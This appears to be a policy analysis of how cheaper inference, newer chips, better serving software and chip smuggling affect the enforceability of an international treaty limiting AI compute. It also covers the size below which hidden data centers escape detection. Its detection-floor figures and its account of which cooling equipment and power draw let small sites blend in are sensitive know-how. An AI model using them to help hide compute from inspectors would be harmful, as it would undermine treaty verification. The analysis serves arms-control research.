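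Quilici and colleagues measured a similar effect within the Blackwell generation. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but a server with eight B300s could cache almost twice as much of V4 Pro's text as one with eight B200s (43 million tokens, compared with 22 million). While serving 384 sessions, the B300s had 91% of the text they needed in their own memory, whereas the B200s had only 73% while serving half as many. When text has dropped out of a chip's memory, the chip has to fetch it from the server's slower ordinary memory or process it again.

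Memory bandwidth has risen less, from 4.8 TB/s on the H200 to 8 TB/s on the B200, but fast links between chips help them make better use of it. In a sparse model, the chips that hold the experts exchange results at every layer, and an ordinary server has fast links among only eight chips. When 72 chips share one fast network, a chip that reads an expert's weights from memory can apply them to tokens from agents across the whole rack. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article by the investment firm Wing, cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which a B200 serving DeepSeek-R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

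The benefit of the rack depends on the model and the software. For MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with 432 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip servers delivered more throughput per dollar than the racks. The program that assigns requests to chips had become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet written well-tuned programs for spreading this model over many chips.

Blackwell chips can also calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot. The B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, almost seven times what an H200 can do at 8 bits. NVIDIA credits programs that mix 4-bit and 8-bit formats for its AgentPerf result, so the practical gain was probably less than sevenfold.

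### Vera Rubin

The results for Vera Rubin are provisional. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an August 2026 post on Nvidia's blog, reported that Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on V4 Pro. Nvidia had run the AgentX sessions itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. The same post puts the GB300 at up to 15 times the Hopper generation. The two figures can't reliably be multiplied to give 450×, because each is taken at the speed where the newer system has its largest advantage, and that speed may differ between the two comparisons.

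In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported a lower figure from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark uses coding and office tasks in which the median text length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 at the 300th. NVIDIA compared runs of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in which each user got at least 50 tokens per second on average, including the wait for the first token.

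| Kimi K3 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 37 | 410 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 |

That is an 11-fold gain per kilowatt and a 28-fold gain per chip. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not the Vera Rubin result. The GB300 served only one request per chip here, compared with 57.5 agents in NVIDIA's AgentPerf figures. Kimi K3 is a larger model and the texts are longer, but the low number also suggests that the GB300 was running far from its most efficient setting.

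Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes two more Vera Rubin results from the same benchmark. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 in total but only 32 for each user, and one request in ten took more than nine seconds to return its first token. A state that ran research agents around the clock could accept slow answers, and would then need far fewer chips for the same output than a company whose customers expect fast ones.

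### Why counting arithmetic undercounts agents

The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic, so it misses most of the gains in memory and communication between chips. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, proposes an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, that also accounts for both. The index estimates how much agentic work each chip can do, in GB300 equivalents.

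According to Nexithon Technologies' summary of the report, a GB300 has about 25 times the agentic capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. Counting H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed would therefore understate the newer chip's agentic capacity tenfold. In the model, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack also has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, but an inspector who measured only arithmetic speed would find almost no difference between the two.

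The index is a model rather than a measurement, but it provides a check on AgentPerf. If a GB300 serves 57.5 agents, a ratio of 25 would mean an H100 serves about 2.3. In AgentPerf, an H200 served only 1.4, although it has three-quarters more memory than an H100. This is further evidence that the H200 could have served more agents with better software, and that the true hardware gain per chip is smaller than 41×.

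The error in a chip count grows as newer chips replace old ones. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li combined the index with chip sales data. Over that year, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×, so agentic capacity per H100-equivalent rose by a factor of about 1.8. If a treaty had capped the world's H100-equivalents but let owners replace old chips, a similar shift would have allowed 1.8 times as many agents. Three such years would allow more than five times as many.

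The effect could be larger on a small exemption, such as the 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents allowed in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Each B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so six of them in an ordinary server would fit within that limit. By Epoch AI's index, they would do the agentic work of nearly 80 H100s. Their 1.6 TB of memory could also hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits, which would not fit in the 1.28 TB of 16 H100s.

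Negotiators could count memory as well as arithmetic, or adopt an index like Epoch AI's. Either would measure inference capacity better than arithmetic alone, but an index depends on the tasks and models used to build it. The rack that looks best for V4 Pro was not the best choice for MiniMax M3, and a model with much smaller caches would make memory less important. The conversion factors would need regular revision, and states would have reason to argue over each change because it would affect how many chips they could keep.

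### Old and smuggled chips

A state with a covert fleet benefits from these hardware gains only if it can obtain the new chips. By Epoch AI's index, hiding one GB300 rack would add as much agentic capacity as hiding 1,800 H100s, although the rack's chips count as only 180 H100-equivalents. Diverting a few of the newest systems could therefore matter more than keeping a large stock of old chips that inspectors had lost track of.

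If an agreement stopped chip production everywhere, a covert fleet could not get better chips than those already hidden, and its capacity might decline as chips failed. The date of the halt would matter a great deal, because a state that had hidden 1,000 GB300s by then would have 25 times the capacity of one that had hidden 1,000 H100s. If production continued under inspection, any state that could divert new chips would keep benefiting from hardware gains.

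Older chips remain useful for many purposes. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s could serve V4 Pro to a few users at a time about as cheaply as B200s, but the H200s fell behind under heavy load because they had too little memory. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese laboratories using H200s could match top US systems on inference at 1 to 5 times the cost, depending on the workload. It points out that marketing comparisons between Hopper and Blackwell ignore the difference in price. A government might accept the extra cost, but it would also have to hide more chips and more power consumption.

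### Domestic chips and Huawei's Horinger data center

A state that cannot import advanced chips may make its own. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of what those chips can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips and has 170 MW of power for its computers. It also estimates that the site's computing power rose from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements, and the efficiency and supply of Huawei's chips. Moving fans on the cooling towers helped show when each building started operating.

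*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) calls Horinger one of China's largest AI data centers. It has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

If Ascend chips served agents as well as H100s with the same arithmetic speed, all of Horinger could run as many agents as about 3,240 GB300s, or 45 racks. At the 1.25 kW per chip in the MLPerf results, those racks would need about 4 MW. Horinger's capacity may be higher, because Huawei also sells "hypernode" servers that link many chips to run large models. Even so, to run the same number of agents, a state limited to Ascend chips would have to hide a much larger fleet that uses much more power than a state with GB300s would.

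Chinese chips will improve, but perhaps slowly. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to open in early 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950 chips, and its projections imply that each chip will count as roughly half an H100. IFP reports that Huawei does not plan a chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

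These national totals are a better guide to an open race than to a covert fleet. A covert fleet may need only hundreds or thousands of chips, and 1% of Horinger would be 810 H100-equivalents, or 50 times the exemption in Scher and colleagues' draft. A weak chip industry can easily supply that many chips, though of lower quality, unless inspectors track each chip that leaves the factory.

### Better software for the same chips

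A halt to chip production would not stop programmers from improving how existing chips serve models, and some of those improvements have been larger than the gain from a new hardware generation. Wing reports that an MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, a 19-fold gain from three changes to an open-source program. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in serving V4 within 26 days. The gains tend to be smaller for models that have been out longer. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes a 2.7-fold gain on existing Nvidia hardware.

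The largest multiples are mostly due to how badly the first version of the software worked. A state that obtained a new model would have equally poor software until others published improvements. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 contributions to open-source serving programs that used their benchmark as a guide.

Ordinary storage can also raise output. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, which ran V4 Pro on eight B300s for eight hours at a time, with 512 active coding sessions. When the server kept old text only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the session. Adding a shared store of flash drives multiplied the number of tokens produced per chip-hour by 3.7. The companies have an interest in the result, since WEKA sells such storage. A treaty that tracked AI chips would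 not restrict flash drives, which are widely used.

Gains from software shrink as it approaches the limits of the chip. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's AI system, Maxwell, wrote a serving program for V4.1-Flash that reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, on the same B200s. doubleAI says the program also beat every comparable published GB300 result, but it compared only setups with up to four chips, which excludes most of the benefit of a 72-chip rack. With 64 to 256 sessions, the program came within about 10% of the most that doubleAI thinks a B200 could produce, so further software work could reduce the number of B200s needed to run the same model by only about a tenth.

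Hopper chips may have more room for improvement, but fewer people are working on them. Quilici and colleagues found that the chips ran Kimi K3 poorly, partly because Nvidia and vLLM's developers had not focused on optimizing the model for Hopper. A state with only old chips might therefore have to write its own programs for each new model. Maxwell's results suggest that it could give much of that work to an AI system.

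## Why the newest models cost more to run

Any given test score gets cheaper to reach over time, but the best model available has usually cost more to run than the best model of a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model rose by 3–18× a year on GPQA Diamond, mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next record takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The estimate is based on only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests.

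Some of the progress in AI scores therefore comes from spending more per question. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved at a rate that would raise a score of 50% to 79% in a year. With the cost of the test held fixed, the score would rise to only 66%. Spending mattered less on the other two tests, where holding the cost fixed slowed progress by less than a fifth.

If the newest models are expensive to run, a state that has just stolen one would at first have to hide a larger fleet of chips to use it. How much this protects a treaty depends on how long the cost stays high.

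### The price of an ARC-AGI puzzle

The best-known case of an expensive record score is from December 2024, when OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The second run used about 172 times as much computation, or 57 million tokens per puzzle. People solved such puzzles for about $5 each.

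OpenAI was not yet selling o3, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other models. The first estimate for the larger run was about $3,000 per puzzle, which is the figure Gundlach and colleagues cite. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the estimate rose to about $30,000 when ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive older model. ARC Prize now uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560 per puzzle. These estimates are all for the same run, and they differ by up to tenfold because ARC Prize assumed different prices.

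A rough chip count is more useful here than any of the prices. At the 1,850 tokens per second per chip that DeepSeek's decode nodes reached in early 2025, the 57 million tokens o3 used per puzzle would occupy one chip for 8.6 hours. ARC Prize recorded 13.8 minutes per puzzle, so each puzzle used the equivalent of about 37 such chips running at once. The true number could be several times higher or lower, because OpenAI has not published o3's size.

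The same score now costs about two cents per puzzle. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports 89.0% at that price for a model that DeepSeek released in July 2026 and that anyone can download. The cost per puzzle has fallen 228,000-fold in 19 months, but most of that fall comes from no longer making 1,024 attempts. The six-attempt run cost $26 per puzzle, so the new model costs 1/1,300 as much and scores 13 points higher. Even this comparison implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 86 a year.

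The o3 preview was also never a practical product. OpenAI released a different version in April 2025, and The Decoder reports that the released model scored only 41% at its low setting. ARC Prize noted at the time of the original test that a large collection of programs that each used little computation could score 81% on a private set of puzzles. The record run therefore showed what OpenAI could do with an enormous budget, rather than how much computation the puzzles required.

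New records do not always cost more to set. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, consists of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 99.9% for about $19,000 in total, while the large o3 run on the much easier first test comes to $456,000 at current prices. To reach that score, Astra needed software that kept its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long sessions. In ARC Prize's standard setup, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves, it scored at most 62.7%, for $26,000. On games that Astra solved in both setups, the added software roughly halved the tokens it used.

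More reasoning even saved money in the standard setup. Astra scored 17.5% for $38,000 at low effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort. Low effort presumably cost more because a model that plans badly makes many more moves.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and longer tasks

Reasoning models write much more text for each answer than earlier models did. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning let the first of them make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. Most of the improvement in their scores came from this extra text, and a smaller part came from reasoning better at the same length. The reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training, but using the models at their full ability cost about 30 times as much as before.

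The leading models are probably also larger than their cheaper rivals. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as OpenAI's best model of eight months earlier. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times as high. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin, while Kimi's price is close to the cost of running it. On those assumptions, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce, which suggests a considerably larger model. Someone who stole GPT-5.5 would still need the chips to cover that higher running cost, but would not pay OpenAI's margin.

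Tasks with many steps cost more to run because an agent's prompt grows as it works. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all 3.4 million that existed at the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6. It calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for reading memory, then adjusted the results to fit 111 real test runs. The last two columns of the table convert its totals into the number of agents that could run at 35 tokens per second each, the slowest speed Epoch AI allowed.

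| Prompt length | Output of all chips, tokens per second | Agents per chip | Chips for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 168 | 60 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 50 | 200 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 4 | 2,400 |

The same model needs 40 times as many chips when its prompts are 16 times as long. The middle row is close to Nvidia's AgentPerf result, in which a GB300 served 57.5 agents with prompts of about 27,000 tokens, although that test used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last row probably overstates how many chips a real agent needs, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas an agent can reuse the cache from its previous step.

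In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for the same effect in prices. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task an agent can complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a human would need. From a METR chart of performance against spending, Ord calculated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost of one task rises from about $10 to $240. On the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost $350 per hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

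Ord calls this moderate evidence that even the hourly cost of the best agents is rising. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's models, because METR estimated their costs from the price of the older o1. The method may also overstate hourly costs, because it divides the budget allowed for each task by the task length, and a successful agent may finish well within its budget. The table above is better evidence that long tasks need more chips, since it does not depend on prices.

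### Ord and Denain on whether the cost lasts

In his article on reinforcement learning, Ord argues more broadly that future gains in capability will add a lasting cost to each use. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, giving the model 100 times as much computation at run time raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much of it.

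By the same ratio, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves performance about as much as tripling the amount of reasoning. Ord finds this pattern in later models too. The older o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5.

Reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the compute it uses, but this mattered less while it was a tiny part of training. If it grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pretraining, total training compute rises by only 9%. But once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in October 2025 that leading companies were close to that point. They would then have to rely on longer reasoning for further gains. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for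 reasoning every time someone uses the model.

In his reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that users pay heavily for this at first. He mainly objects that the cost of any particular task then falls quickly.

Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or 5× a year. Denain puts the general trend at very roughly 5–10× a year. A job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, or $2,000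 at the slower one.

Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better training methods can make the line steeper. Denain cites a study in which one method of reinforcement learning produced a line more than twice as steep as another's, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did. Doubling the slope in Ord's chart would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to about 100-fold, the same as for reasoning.

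The two positions are mostly compatible. Ord gives good reason to expect that a new capability will be expensive to use at first, and Denain agrees. Denain gives strong evidence that it won't stay expensive, although the FrontierMath comparison involves only two models. He adds that the decline in cost may slow, because models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models. Neither shows how quickly the cost of long agent tasks falls.

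The FrontierMath figures don't show exactly how many fewer chips a covert fleet would need. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the price per token nearly tripled. If the higher price reflects a larger model, the same work takes about a third as many chips as before. If part of the increase is profit, the number of chips fell further, by up to a factor of 8.6.

A state limited to one stolen model cannot switch to a successor, but it can train the model to use fewer tokens when it reasons. According to Denain, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between two versions released in 2025. If Ord's estimate of the trade-off is right, cutting the number of tokens to a third this way would take ten times as much reinforcement learning. A limit on post-training, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, could therefore prevent much of this saving.

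### Shortages of chips and memory

Demand for AI has also grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's study of a possible compute crunch estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4× a year. It estimates that demand grows about 10× a year, based on how many tokens Google and the industry as a whole process. If both rates continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply each year.

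Demand is harder to estimate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers may spend $300 a day on AI. If all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as these companies' staff, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips in the table could easily supply that with short prompts, but perhaps not with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

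Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is likely near, and expects the largest models to become more expensive while ordinary users move to smaller ones. It stresses that the estimate is uncertain. Token counts don't show how large the models are, so part of the 10× growth in tokens may come from small models that need few chips. By May 2026, Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at busy hours.

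Chip manufacturers are expanding, but not fast enough to meet demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that its customers still wanted more. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. He attributes the early 2026 shortage to sudden demand from a single use, software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centers to relieve it.

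Memory chips are also scarce, because AI data centers use so much of the supply, and the shortage has made phones and computers more expensive. Every leading AI chip uses high-bandwidth memory, so a prolonged shortage would limit how many AI chips anyone can build.

Chip shortages make hidden chips more expensive to acquire and give a government more reason to use its chips openly to earn money. But they do not increase the number of chips a given group of agents needs. They could also mislead a treaty's inspectors. If chip rents doubled while better models halved the computation per answer, the price of an answer would stay the same, but a covert fleet could do the same work with half as many chips. Companies also have more reason to find efficient ways to serve models when chips are scarce, and some of those methods become public.

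### What an old model is worth

The advantage a state gets from a cheap old model depends on what its rivals can run. When the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe brings a capability within a small actor's reach, the leaders usually already have a better one because of the performance effect.

If a state secretly runs 10,000 agents on 1,000 chips, and the number of chips needed falls by a factor of three each year, it will need only 37 chips after three years. If no one else is limited, rivals will by then have models three years newer. The world's capacity to run models, growing 3.4× a year, will also have grown 39-fold, so the state's share would have fallen by the same factor even if it kept all 1,000 chips. Its old agents could still do useful work but would give it little edge over anyone.

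Suppose instead that a treaty keeps all other states at the level of permitted models. The cheating state's hidden agents are still better than anything a law-abiding rival can use, and after three years it needs only 37 chips to run them, so there is less evidence of its cheating. The cost of running frontier models no longer helps the treaty either, because nobody releases a larger or slower-thinking model and the state does not have to spend more to stay ahead. The number of chips it needs would fall more slowly if the treaty also restricted research into efficiency.

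Having a better model matters most when rivals compete directly. Pilz and colleagues point to algorithmic trading, where being slightly faster than a rival can bring in most of the profit. Cyber conflict is partly similar. Without a freeze, defenders can use newer models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them with older ones. Under a freeze, a state with a forbidden model might find weaknesses that nobody else can find with their own models, unless the treaty allows an inspected facility to run stronger models for defence.

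A model's advantage over its rivals is a poor measure of dangers that do not depend on beating a rival. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. An old model that could help make such an agent would stay dangerous however much the leading models improved, and its user might need to run only a few copies.

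Law-abiding states would also have far more chips and could use some to compensate for weaker models. In the o3 test, 172 times as much computation raised the score by 12 points. A state with 172,000 declared chips could in principle close a gap of that size against a hidden fleet of 1,000. This works only for tasks where the state can pick out the best of many attempts. Also, 12 points on a puzzle test may be much less than the difference between a permitted model and a forbidden one.

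## How small a hidden data center can be found

A treaty can stay enforceable even if a covert fleet shrinks a great deal, as long as inspectors can still find it. The detection floor is the size of the smallest secret facility they can expect to find. Researchers working from public sources estimate that, if the owner does nothing to hide the site, the floor is about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Nvidia's GB300 chips could run 10,000 agents on about a thirtieth of that power.

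### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

*How to Catch a GPU*, a paper by Koopmanschap and Barten at the Existential Risk Observatory, starts from the principle that inspectors must control any set of chips large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors then have to stop monitored chips from doing anything forbidden, bring newly made chips into monitored facilities, and find undeclared existing chips. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for the enforcement breaking point, the amount of computing power below which the available methods stop working. As the computing power needed for a dangerous capability falls, a treaty has to control ever smaller sets of chips, and their size eventually reaches the highest of these points.

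There is no obvious size below which monitoring a declared facility stops working. Inspectors can use cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work to check what each chip is doing, and if they still have doubts, they can cut the power to the whole building. These methods work as well on 100 chips as on 100,000, though a lower threshold means more facilities to watch and higher costs.

Tracking new chips also remains effective, because so few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A state that needs only a few chips can divert a shipment more easily, and secret chip factories might eventually become possible. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

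Inspectors don't know where to look for undeclared chips, and the smaller a facility is, the more ordinary buildings it resembles. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect finding undeclared chips to be the first task to fail. They also found that the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on monitoring declared chips than on the other two tasks.

If no new chip can escape tracking, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when a state joins the agreement. If that search misses any, the state has a fixed stock of hidden chips, which better models and software can make more useful every year.

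### What a data center looks like at three sizes

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a data center is recognizable from the outside mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
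| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses chillers instead of towers, and these would not look odd on a mid-size hotel. A facility with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container and has no distinctive outward sign.

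Electricity records also work better for finding large data centers than small ones. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have large, steady loads, but inspectors could plausibly check a list of that length. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and a load of that size could go unnoticed among millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone. Inspectors would also need the utilities' cooperation to see the records, which they don't need for satellite images.

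### The evidence for a 10 MW floor

The 10 MW figure rests largely on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

These results are weak evidence for a precise limit. The sample had no data center between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest size the program can recognise could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that the program can't recognise small sites. A program that recognised half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time.

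Searching a whole country is harder than recognising data centers in a test set. A program that wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 would give inspectors 1,000 false leads if it scanned a million buildings. Epoch AI maps large data centers using news, permits and satellite images. 404 Media quotes its warning that sites under 100 MW may escape notice and could add up to a lot of computing power. Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites, so a government that searched methodically should do better at finding small ones.

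In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it could get the chips. They estimated that 5,000 H100s would need about 6 MW, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes use. Their untested judgment is consistent with a detection floor of 10 MW. They were worried about training, in which 20 such clusters might work together as one cluster of 100,000 chips, but a state could split up a fleet for inference even more easily.

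Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding each of ten sites, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. One discovery could expose the violation even if the other sites stayed hidden.

The floor is also better stated in megawatts than in chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6× a year. If the floor stayed at 10 MW, a site just below it could hold about ten times as much computing power after five years. Some of this efficiency gain has already happened. A 72-chip GB300 rack counts as 180 H100-equivalents and draws up to about 140 kW, so 56 racks provide about 10,000 H100-equivalents and draw up to about 8 MW. That is below the 10 MW in the table and in the range where Clymer's program had no test cases.

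### Counting chips

Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data center would also spend most of their time at sites without AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. Scher and Thiergart, who prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, point out that over 80% of data-center power goes to work other than AI.

Chip counting depends on knowing how many chips exist and who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many are unaccounted for.

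| Owner | Millions |
|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

These figures are described as chips but appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

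Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Most of the million is probably not hidden, because the "other" owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories, according to Epoch AI. But a million would be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 each, so even a small fraction could matter.

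The data are also too imprecise to show whether a million are missing. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPU chips alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the whole unexplained remainder. Inspectors can also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the total to particular facilities.

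Treaty inspectors could do much better than outside researchers, because manufacturers could hand over their records and owners would have to declare their chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. The count would still miss any chips that had disappeared before the treaty began.

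### What smuggling shows

US export controls are a real-world test of how well governments keep track of AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total and roughly a third of China's.

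Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. For the first, it took public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total because some claims may be false or overstated, and then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one handles and added an allowance for sales outside that market, which gave about 700,000.

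The agreement between the estimates is somewhat reassuring, but each spans about a factor of ten. The most uncertain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors say a scheme involving the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. Authorities arrested Supermicro cofounder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw in March 2026, and he has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026).

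The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is closer to what treaty inspectors would face. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If those figures are right, a physical count can show that about 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, but not where they went. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

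Trade statistics point to smuggling on a similar scale, though they do not prove it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that from April 2024 to June 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Documents that identify particular chips cover far less trade. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigated the trade through public records, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought for $1.7 million. It says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

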